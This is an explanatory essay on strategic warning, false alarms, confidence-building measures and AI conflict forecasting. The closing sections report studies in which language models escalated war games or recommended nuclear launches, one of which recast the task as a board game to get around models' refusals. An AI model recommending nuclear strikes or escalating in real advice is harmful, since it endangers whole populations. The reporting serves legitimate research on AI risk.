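Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance in any month that a rival is preparing a surprise attack. A warning system catches 90 per cent of real preparations and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the other months. In 100,000 months, the system would catch 90 of 100 real preparations and raise 1,998 false alarms in the other 99,900 months. Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms would be real, so after an alarm the chance that the rival is preparing an attack is about 4 per cent.

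People often guess a much higher figure because they focus on the 90 per cent and forget how rare attacks are. But an alarm is still informative, since an attack is about 43 times as likely after an alarm as before it.

The government can make the system more sensitive by accepting weaker evidence, but the system will then also react to more exercises and other harmless activity. The table shows how this might work:

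| Evidence needed for an alarm | Real preparations caught | Quiet months with a false alarm | False alarms for each real one | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 0.2% | 3 | 23% |
| Moderate | 90% | 2% | 22 | 4% |
| Weak | 99% | 10% | 101 | 1% |

The government misses 40 per cent of attacks with the strong standard and almost none with the weak one, but the weak standard produces an alarm about every ten months. Only better information, such as from a spy in the rival's high command, can reduce missed attacks and false alarms at the same time.

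Whether a government should act on an alarm depends on how much acting costs. Suppose calling up the reserves costs $200 million, and having them ready would save $10 billion if an attack came. The call-up is then worthwhile if the chance of attack is above 2 per cent. An alarm that means a 4 per cent chance of attack justifies the call-up, even though the alarm is probably false. But if the government switches to the weak standard, an alarm means only a 1 per cent chance of attack, and the call-up is no longer worth the money.

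The starting probability of an attack also rises in a serious crisis, perhaps from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. The same moderate alarm would then mean a 70 per cent chance of attack. However, frightened rivals also hold more exercises and move more troops, so false alarms become more common. If the system raised an alarm in 20 per cent of cases where no attack was coming, an alarm would mean only a 19 per cent chance of attack.

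### When the response changes the danger

The calculation so far does not include the rival's response. Mobilizing may provoke a rival that had not planned to attack, or deter one that had.

Suppose the government mobilizes after every alarm under the moderate standard, and that mobilizing deters a third of the detected attacks but starts a war after 1 per cent of the false alarms. Over the 100,000 months, mobilizing prevents 30 wars and causes about 20. If it deters only a tenth of the detected attacks, it prevents 9 and still causes about 20.

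There are 22 false alarms for each real one, so mobilizing prevents more wars than it causes only if it is more than 22 times as likely to deter a real attacker as to provoke a peaceful rival. The required ratio is only about 3 with the strong standard, but about 101 with the weak one. A very sensitive warning system is therefore most dangerous when the response to an alarm looks threatening. It does much less harm if the first response is to check the report or to protect aircraft that the enemy might destroy on the ground.

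Counting wars also leaves out the benefit of being ready for a war that happens anyway. Soviet readiness in 1941 would probably not have prevented the German invasion, but it would have been very helpful once the invasion began.

Deterrence makes warning systems hard to judge, because an alarm that prevents an attack looks just like a false one afterwards. If mobilizing deters 30 of the 90 attacks in this example, officials will count 60 correct alarms and 2,028 apparently false ones, and may stop trusting a system that works. If Egypt did plan to attack in May 1973 and the Israeli alert helped deter it, Dayan and Elazar were right in May, and Israel was wrong to conclude from the absence of an attack that the alarm had been false.

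Like Admiral Davidson with his warning about Taiwan, Blinken hoped to be wrong. He told the UN Security Council on 17 February 2022 that if Russia did not invade, "we will be relieved that Russia changed course and proved our predictions wrong", and that he would gladly accept any criticism (Rev transcript, 2022). He risked a good deal of criticism, because Colin Powell had told the same body in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. *Not to start a war but to prevent one* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2022) made the comparison at once. If Putin had backed down, many people would have concluded that American intelligence had failed again.

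### Weighing several explanations

After reviewing how American analysts had misread the Soviet war scare, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed in 1990 that intelligence estimates on matters of national survival set out every major explanation of a rival's behavior. Analysts would rate each one by its probability and by the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it.

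The Board listed three explanations that analysts could have considered in 1984. It did not put numbers on them, but the method might have worked like this:

| Explanation of Soviet behaviour | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda to slow the American military build-up | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| A power struggle, or an attempt to shift blame for the weak economy | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
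| Real fear of an American first strike | 20% | 20 | 4.0 |

Real fear is the least likely explanation here, but it deserves the most attention. The Board thought an analyst in 1984 could reasonably have considered it less likely than the others, though the Board believed this would have been a mistake. Such an analyst could still have advised the government to be careful with its exercises.

The Board also argued that analysts who look for one firm conclusion tend to assume that tomorrow will be like today and that a rival thinks as they do. It did not ask for more dissenting opinions, because it did not want estimates to become a debating contest. In Israel, the method would have given ministers a full account of a possible attack, rather than only the judgment "low probability".

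The method works best when caution has few drawbacks and the same response suits all the serious dangers. In 1983 restraint had fairly few drawbacks for the United States. Stalin had a harder problem, because one explanation of German behaviour was a reason to mobilize and another was a reason to avoid anything that might provoke an attack.

Suppose a war does 100 units of damage to a country that is unprepared and 60 to one that is prepared. If the rival is going to attack anyway, preparing prevents 40 units of damage. If the rival is not going to attack, preparing might provoke a war that does 60. If preparing were certain to provoke that war, the country should prepare only if it thought the chance that the rival would attack anyway was above 60 per cent. If preparing had only a 10 per cent chance of provoking war, that threshold would fall to about 13 per cent. The decision depends heavily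 on how the rival would react, which the Board's two weights do not include.

The method could also make a frightened government more dangerous. A Soviet analyst in 1983 could have given an American first strike a 1 per cent probability and a harm score of 1,000, and concluded that it outweighed everything else. RYaN's officers counted cars in car parks for much the same reason. If both sides reasoned this way, each could keep alarming the other. Analysts therefore need to estimate the harm of acting on a wrong explanation as well as of rejecting a right one.

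The Board accepted that no reorganization would produce such estimates unless policymakers insisted on them. Stalin's government discouraged them. Ivan Proskurov, who ran Soviet military intelligence in 1939–40, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views, and his career prospered.

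## Confidence-building measures

Warning systems raise false alarms partly because an exercise and the first stage of an attack can look much the same from outside. Since the 1960s, rival governments have agreed on practices that help them tell the two apart, which diplomats call confidence-building measures. These include giving notice of large exercises and letting foreign officers inspect them.

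### Why following the rules is informative

A worried neighbour learns more from a promise to announce every large exercise six weeks ahead than from a promise not to attack. Announcing exercises is little trouble for a peaceful army, but it would give away a planned surprise attack.

Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A is preparing to attack. Suppose also that A would follow the rules of a confidence-building measure 90 per cent of the time if it were peaceful, but only 5 per cent of the time if it were preparing to attack. B should then lower its estimate to about 0.6 per cent if A follows the rules, and raise it to about 51 per cent if A breaks them. But if peaceful states broke the rules half the time, a breach would raise B's estimate only to about 17 per cent. An attacker can therefore go unnoticed more easily when peaceful states often break the rules.

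Notices can also reduce false alarms. In the moderate warning system described earlier, only about 4 per cent of alarms were real. If notices let analysts dismiss three-quarters of the false alarms, that share would rise to about 15 per cent. But analysts may also dismiss an attack disguised as an exercise, as Israeli analysts did in 1973.

A hotline message is easy to send, so it reveals little about the sender's intentions, but it can quickly clear up an accident when both governments want peace. Limits on the size of military exercises make a surprise attack harder to prepare even if neither side trusts the other, much as better-protected missiles make striking first less attractive.

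### Costly reassurance

A state can also try to reassure a rival without an agreement. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) finds, in a rational-choice model, that this can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Suppose A is considering withdrawing tanks from its border, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B will respond in kind. Winning B's trust is worth 10 units to a peaceful A, but only 4 to an aggressive A, which would later exploit that trust. If B takes advantage of the withdrawal, A suffers a loss. A peaceful A will accept a possible loss of up to 15 units (0.6 × 10 = 0.4 × 15), but an aggressive A will accept only up to 6. A withdrawal that risks 10 units is therefore good evidence that A is peaceful. If deceiving B were worth 12 units to an aggressive A, however, an aggressive A would risk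 up to 18, and no withdrawal would distinguish a peaceful A from an aggressive one.

The American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a practical version in 1962, which he described as an arms race in reverse. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A government following it would:

- announce each step in advance and carry it out on schedule, even without a promise in return
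- invite the rival to respond, but leave it to choose how
- choose steps of different kinds that the rival can check
- take larger risks only as the rival responds
- keep enough nuclear weapons throughout to retaliate against an attack.

Osgood's small first steps are safe, but by Kydd's reasoning they are unconvincing, because an aggressor could safely take them too. The steps become persuasive only if later ones are riskier.

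President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The two superpowers agreed on a hotline ten days later and signed a partial test ban in August. But the Cuban missile crisis had already given both leaders good reason to want such agreements.

### Gorbachev's troop cuts

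The best-known test of costly reassurance is Gorbachev's speech of 7 December 1988, *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session* (Gorbachev, 1988). He announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, without waiting for the West to do the same. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them, and would withdraw units trained to cross rivers under fire.

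Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive show that in the summer of 1988 officials planned the reduction of 500,000 troops as part of mutual cuts. They then realised that a treaty would have to wait for a new American president, and they did not want to lose momentum, so they decided to make the cut unilaterally.

Some Americans doubted that the Soviet Union was giving up much. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* put Soviet strength at 5,096,000, which made the cut about a tenth. The Soviet Union would still have more than twice as many people under arms as the United States. The paper also noted that the Soviet Union was running short of eligible recruits anyway, and asked whether the cut would remove combat troops or construction workers. These doubts were reasonable, because a cut that a government would have made anyway does not show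 that it is peaceful.

Withdrawing the tank divisions and river-crossing units answers part of this objection, since an army planning to invade West Germany would have wanted to keep them. Dulles dismissed a much larger Soviet cut in 1956, so the number of soldiers was probably less important than which ones left and whether foreigners could check. By 1988 Western officers were already inspecting Soviet exercises.

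The West did not respond step by step as Osgood had recommended. President George H. W. Bush's government spent months reviewing its policy before proposing large mutual cuts in May 1989. A RAND paper, *Gorbachev and GRIT*, asks whether arms control succeeded because of the unilateral actions or in spite of them. Their effect is hard to isolate because Gorbachev also pulled his army out of Afghanistan and, in 1989, let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall. His refusal to save those governments probably did more to convince Western leaders than any troop cut. The refusal was also a risk that, in Kydd's model, an untrustworthy state would be less willing to take.

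### The main agreements

| Year | Agreement | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline | A direct text link between Washington and Moscow for emergencies |
| 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | American and Soviet warships keep clear of each other and do not stage mock attacks on each other. Yearly review |
| 1975 | Helsinki Final Act | 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops |
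| 1986 | Stockholm Document | 42 days' notice of activities with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Inspection without a right of refusal |
| 1987 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange official notices at any hour |
| 1988 | Launch notification agreement | At least 24 hours' notice of American and Soviet launches of long-range ballistic missiles |
| 1990 | Vienna Document | Adds yearly data on forces and a way to question unusual activity |
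| 1992 | Open Skies Treaty | Unarmed observation flights over all of each member's territory |

The hotline carried text because leaders are more likely to misunderstand spoken words, especially through an interpreter. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not think the planes were joining the war.

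The Helsinki rules of 1975 were weak. The commitment was political, not legally binding, and on Soviet territory it applied only within 250 kilometres of the European border, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986). Inviting observers was voluntary. In 1981 the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise, Zapad-81, without giving the number of troops.

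The Stockholm Document closed many of these gaps. Its rules extended to the Ural Mountains, and governments had to invite observers to exercises with at least 17,000 troops. An exercise with more than 75,000 troops could go ahead only if the government had announced it two calendar years earlier. Any participating state could demand an inspection. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36, even if it disputed the reasons for the request. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area by land or air. But no state had to accept more than three inspections a year, and it could keep inspectors out of restricted sites.

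A central reason for giving notice of military exercises was the fear that one might hide an attack, as some Soviet commanders apparently suspected of Able Archer 83. Able Archer cannot have inspired the Stockholm conference, because governments had agreed to hold the conference two months before the exercise. The Stockholm rules covered only activities in the field, so they would not have required NATO to announce a headquarters exercise like Able Archer.

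Advance notice of a rocket launch is useful only if it reaches the radar operators. In January 1995, Russian operators detected a research rocket rising off Norway, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks before, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews.

### Did they change anyone's expectations?

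Many of these agreements came after relations had improved, so they may have reflected trust more than they created it. In the Stockholm talks, for example, negotiators spent most of the first eighteen months arguing about whether to adopt general declarations, as the Soviet Union wanted, or concrete measures, according to the U.S. Department of State. The talks gained momentum after Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva, and success looked likely only when the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in the late summer of 1986.

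Soviet governments had long resisted foreign inspectors, so accepting them was itself new evidence that Soviet policy had changed. Inspections also let Western governments check, year after year, whether the change was real. An agreement can therefore result from better relations and still help them last.

In a 2010 article, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members negotiate the Vienna Document, called the document and a treaty limiting conventional forces "an anchor of stability" in the early 1990s. The OSCE doubted that the big powers would have worked together over the war in Yugoslavia without the restrictions these agreements placed on them. This is hard to test because Russia was weak at the time and on good terms with the West, and either could explain its cooperation.

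The stronger evidence comes from agreements that kept working when relations were bad. In 1985 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the Incidents at Sea Agreement a quiet success, because serious incidents had become less common even though détente had collapsed. Neither navy gains from an accidental collision, so both have reason to follow the rules even if they don't trust each other. But the agreement did not stop the American flights towards the Soviet border in the early 1980s, which raised Soviet fears of attack more than a minor collision at sea would have.

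### How states get round the rules

The Stockholm Document makes an exception for exercises that begin without warning to the troops involved. A government has to announce these only when they start, and it need not invite observers unless they last more than 72 hours. Armies need such exercises to test whether they can respond quickly, but the exception also lets a government assemble a large force without advance notice.

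On 26 February 2014, President Putin ordered a snap exercise involving about 150,000 troops, many of them in western Russia. The next day, Russian soldiers without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea. Ukraine's generals had to worry about a much larger invasion while deciding how to respond.

A government can also avoid scrutiny by describing one large exercise as several small ones, because the rules count troops who take part in a single activity under a single command. Under later versions of the Vienna Document, governments had to invite observers once an exercise reached 13,000 troops. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 for their Zapad exercise in 2017, but Western governments thought the true total was several times higher.

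Dangerous military movements can go unobserved even when countries comply honestly with these measures. The OSCE points out that the deployments before the August 2008 war between Russia and Georgia were too small to require observers. Other members also tend to use up a country's three yearly inspections in the first months of the year, so a government that wants to hide military activity can wait until the inspections are over.

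Before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia and Belarus avoided the rules more openly. In January 2022 Russia turned down a Latvian inspection, citing the pandemic. In February, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, the Baltic states asked Belarus to explain the exercise it was holding with Russia. Belarus replied that the forces were below the limit, but NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops there. Part of the invasion force crossed into Ukraine from Belarus on 24 February.

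These refusals should have been strong evidence of an attack, but snap exercises had become common by then. According to the encyclopedia article, both Western and Russian forces were holding more of them near borders by 2020. Western governments learned of the danger mainly from satellites and secret intelligence.

Confidence-building measures can correct a false expectation of attack, but they were never likely to stop a government that had decided to attack, so it would be unfair to judge them only by the invasion of Ukraine. The more serious criticism is that members did not fix the measures' weaknesses. Around 2016 some governments proposed lower thresholds and more inspections, but Russia said it wanted a broader arms control agreement first. Lower thresholds would not have made Russia honest in 2022, but they would have made it harder for Belarus to claim it was obeying the rules.

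### What still operates in late 2026

The measures between Russia and the West have mostly decayed. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020 and Russia left in December 2021. The treaty remains in force, but neither country can use it to observe the other. The Vienna Document is still formally in effect. OSCE members promised in 2011 to reissue it at least every five years, but they have not agreed on a new version since, and Russia stopped supplying its yearly data in 2023. Some of the old practices continue. For example, Belarus invited foreign officers, including Americans, to watch the Zapad exercise in September 2025.

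New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It also provided for inspections and data exchanges, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In August, the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported that there was still no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

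The 1988 agreement to give notice of missile launches is separate from New START, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to give these notices. They are among the most useful measures left because they could prevent a radar operator from mistaking a test for an attack.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the declaration gave no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. The leaders also repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the five main nuclear powers had affirmed the same sentence in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine.

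The United States and China have more working channels:

- Their crisis communication group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. The Chinese defence ministry said that they had discussed how to avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation", according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026).
- Naval and air officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review how both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, as Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports.
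- In September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, but Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, notes that the Chinese statement gave few details.

These channels tend to close when relations worsen, just when they would be most useful. China cut off several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) reports that the two defence ministers were speaking again by April 2024. The only recent formal meeting on nuclear arms control took place in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The American and Soviet navies treated their talks as protection against accidents, but a government that suspends talks to show displeasure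 is using them as a reward for good behaviour.

The two governments also mean different things by their shared goal of "strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compares their accounts of a May 2026 summit and finds that Washington emphasized practical deals while Beijing emphasized a doctrine. Such vagueness can help leaders reach an agreement, but in a crisis each side might think the other had broken it.

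### Measures on military AI

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such joint statement by the two countries. Compliance would be hard to verify, because inspectors cannot easily tell how much a commander relies on software, and engineers can change the software after the inspectors leave. The statement also does not rule out using AI to analyse warnings or recommend a response, as long as a person makes the final decision.

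In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with a round due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording. It leaves open what counts as an incident and whether the channel covers military systems. Their first dialogue on AI was part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

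If the channel does cover military systems, it could be useful after an accident. Suppose an autonomous Chinese drone rams an American ship because of a fault. A quick explanation might prevent retaliation, but a government that had ordered the attack could also blame a fault. The ship's captain would have more reason to believe the explanation if China grounded its other drones of the same type, because an attacker would want to keep using them.

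The defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2021 that states write rules for autonomous vehicles modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Such rules might set how close a drone can come to a warship, or require it to signal that no human is steering it. They would be useful because a ship's crew can check how a drone behaves without seeing its code.

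## AI systems that forecast conflict

Governments and international organizations use AI to forecast conflict, mostly civil wars and local violence. The KGB tried something similar with its computer model in the 1970s, but kept the scores secret. Many of today's forecasts are public, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

### Early-warning systems

Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run one of the leading systems, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, or VIEWS. It works roughly like this:

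1. Researchers collect data on past violence and on conditions that make violence more likely. Nearby oil or diamonds are one example, because rebels who win can expect to profit from them.
2. Machine-learning algorithms look for patterns that preceded earlier violence.
3. Each month the system forecasts how many people will die in conflicts involving a government, up to 36 months ahead. It also gives the probability that deaths will pass certain thresholds. Uppsala University says it covers the whole world by country. For Africa and the Middle East, according to PRIO, it also makes a forecast for each square of 55 by 55 kilometres.
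4. The researchers publish the forecasts. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the EU's diplomatic service use them, according to The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* (2026).

In December 2025 PRIO announced the five places where VIEWS forecast the most battle deaths in 2026: Ukraine, Israel and the Palestinian territories, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria. Polskie Radio reported that the forecast for Ukraine was 28,300 deaths. Iran was not among the five, although Israel and the United States attacked it less than three months later. A list of the highest expected death tolls can leave out a country with a real but modest risk of war, so the omission was not necessarily a mistake. But a government worried about a new war needs to know about such a risk.

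Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at UNDP, told The Economist that his team finds only three public models useful, and only where fighting has already begun. He considers all models unreliable at predicting new conflicts. The three include VIEWS and CAST. The non-profit ACLED runs CAST and pays about 150 researchers to record riots, military attacks and other political violence. CAST uses these records to forecast such events up to six months ahead. UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use it. CAST correctly forecast that the Brazilian state of Ceará would have two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023, but one selected success is little evidence of its overall accuracy.

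Some systems try harder to catch new conflicts. Researchers at the University of Cambridge analyse newspaper text, which can reveal rising tension in countries with no recent violence, and they call their estimates "ambitious". Another tool forecasts conflicts that will kill at least ten people over the next year. Half of the conflicts it predicts do not happen, according to World Resources Institute's *Conflict Forecast* (2024). Small conflicts are easier to predict than surprise attacks between major powers because they are much more common, so the same record would be excellent for warnings of such attacks.

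IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts* also criticizes most academic models for estimating how often countries go to war in normal times, when an official who sees troops moving needs to know how often similar crises have got worse.

### Defence ministries and the forecast for Iran

Less is publicly known about forecasting in defence ministries and intelligence agencies. A university of the German armed forces is building a "prediction hub" for the defence ministry that will analyse satellite and drone images. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), a proposal from an American think tank, calls for a simulation that would run thousands of times to find ways a conflict might start. In the proposal's earlier phases, analysts would treat the models' outputs as data points to compare, not as finished intelligence.

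Anshu Roy, the founder of Rhombus Power, said his company's system had warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine months ahead, according to The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023). Nobody can tell how impressive this is without a record of the system's other warnings.

RAND, an American think tank that often works for the US government, completed a system called Integrated Strategic Forecasting in February 2026. When The Economist asked RAND to try it on Iran, the system gave a 20 per cent chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. The magazine, which seems to be the only published source for the figure, did not explain how the system reached it. The system had no classified intelligence, and nobody vetted its inputs or outputs, though RAND's staff would normally do so for a government agency.

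The system's estimate of 20 per cent was higher than many experts would go, according to The Economist, but close to a publicly available market estimate. Improve the News' *Will the Islamic Republic of Iran Experience Regime Collapse by 2027?* reports that on 4 May, ten days before The Economist's article appeared, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that the regime would fall at 19 per cent.

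The forecast covers the period to 31 December 2026, and a single outcome cannot show whether 20 per cent was right. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the regime lasts the year, a forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.04 and a forecast of 5 per cent scores 0.0025. If it falls, they score 0.64 and about 0.90. Survival would slightly favour the sceptics, but an event with a 20 per cent chance does not happen four times in five. RAND would have to publish many such forecasts before anyone could judge the system.

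### Language models and a war they had not read about

Language models are hard to test on past wars because their training data may include the outcomes. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) avoided this problem by testing five models on the war with Iran, which began after the models' training data ended. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026 and wrote 42 questions, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. For each question, a model received news reports from before the relevant moment and gave a probability.

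The score was 1 minus the average gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster would get 1 and someone who always said 50 per cent would get 0.5. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic questions, at 0.79, and scored 0.67 on political questions and on questions about whether the war would escalate or spread. On three questions from 3 March about whether the war would widen, they averaged only 0.55.

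This scoring method rewards overconfidence. A forecaster who correctly thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.58 for saying so, but 0.70 for claiming to be certain it will happen. Li and colleagues accept that bold answers can inflate the scores, and they treat them as secondary to the models' reasoning. They also did not ask people the same questions.

Some answers may also draw on news from after their stated dates. The paper quotes one answer under 28 February that discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader, which the paper's own timeline dates to 3 March. The quotation may instead be listed under the wrong date.

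The models' answers also depended on the question. On the day before the attack, most of them treated open conflict as likely when asked about American strikes, but all of them predicted a fairly quick settlement when asked how the dispute would end. An official who asked only the second question would have greatly underestimated the risk of open conflict.

### Are they as good as the best human forecasters?

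The main test comparing AI systems with human forecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs continuously. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases, including ACLED's records of violence. The AI systems are compared with a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

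In late 2025, superforecasters still led the best language models by 0.017 points on the Brier score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that the models would catch up in November 2026. They did so by July 2026, when the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the difference between several AI systems and the superforecasters was small enough to be due to chance.

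Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute is comparing improving AI systems with human forecasts that all date from 2024. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems in tournaments on another platform, Metaculus.

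For questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives each forecaster the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by August 2026 none of the forecasters, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price. If a market existed for such a question, a government could therefore do about as well by reading the market price as by consulting one of these forecasters.

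The best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters across a broad range of questions. These include questions about share prices and economic statistics, so similar overall accuracy does not show that the two are equally good at predicting wars. Wars between major powers are so rare that neither people nor AI systems have much of a record of forecasting them.

### Language models as advisers

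A model that forecasts well may still give dangerous advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, including 76 about crises. In each crisis, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of their answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. They recommended one or the other 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference could reflect bias or how the two countries actually behave.

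The models' advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others, so chance could determine whether an official was advised to make a nuclear threat.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports a much harsher test with very different results. Nine models advised a country whose leaders expected the models to win. The enemy had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. Five of the models launched in most runs under every condition, even when their side was going to win anyway.

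Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when it was already winning and the prompt was in English, but never when the prompt was in Japanese. Adding an instruction to do all its analysis in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. The launch rates therefore measure how models play a game in which launching always wins, and are weak evidence of what the same models would tell a government.

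### Language models as players

Other researchers have let models make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues ran war games between invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, including one game of each model against itself. The models led two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, both assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

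The study's best-known figure is the 95 per cent in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Payne's paper gives this as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which could mean only announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Elsewhere, the paper gives the same figure as the share of games that "saw tactical nuclear use".

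The second figure counts every game in which a player reached level 450 on a scale that ends at 1,000. Level 450 is a limited nuclear strike, but levels 850 and 950 are threats, so a player who only threatened to destroy cities would count as having used nuclear weapons. The game also made some choices more extreme at random, to imitate accidents. The 95 per cent figure is therefore an accurate measure of nuclear signalling but only an upper limit for nuclear use. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and accidents turned lesser choices by GPT-5.2 into it twice.

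The models misjudged each other in different ways. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by 43 points, while Gemini overestimated it by 55. Claude had almost no average bias but could still be badly wrong. In one game, Claude was far ahead with one turn left and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won. Errors like this fit the deterrence model better than the spiral model, because the loser underestimated its rival.

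Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour greatly. It lost all four games against the other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. Its median peak escalation rose from level 175 to level 900. The games with deadlines also had more alarming stories, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. In one story, players read that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". In another, they read about the nuclear taboo and then that all options must be considered.

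The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. No model chose any of the eight possible concessions, which is less surprising when conceding meant losing territory. However, the rules did not determine everything, since when GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

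GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its results show how much the set-up matters:

| Task | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Advise a nuclear state in a crisis (Jensen and colleagues) | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Advise a state that is expected to win and is safe from retaliation (Touchent) | Launched in 93–100% of runs, depending on the condition |
| Play a leader with no deadline (Payne) | Reached level 450 or higher in 17% of games |
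| Play a leader with a deadline (Payne) | Reached level 450 or higher in every game |

None of the three studies gave people the same tasks, so they do not show whether the models were more warlike than human advisers or leaders. In an earlier war game about the United States and China, Lamparth's team found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Developers have since released newer models than those tested. Jensen's team and Touchent tested later versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne did, but on different tasks, so the results do not show whether the newer versions are more restrained.

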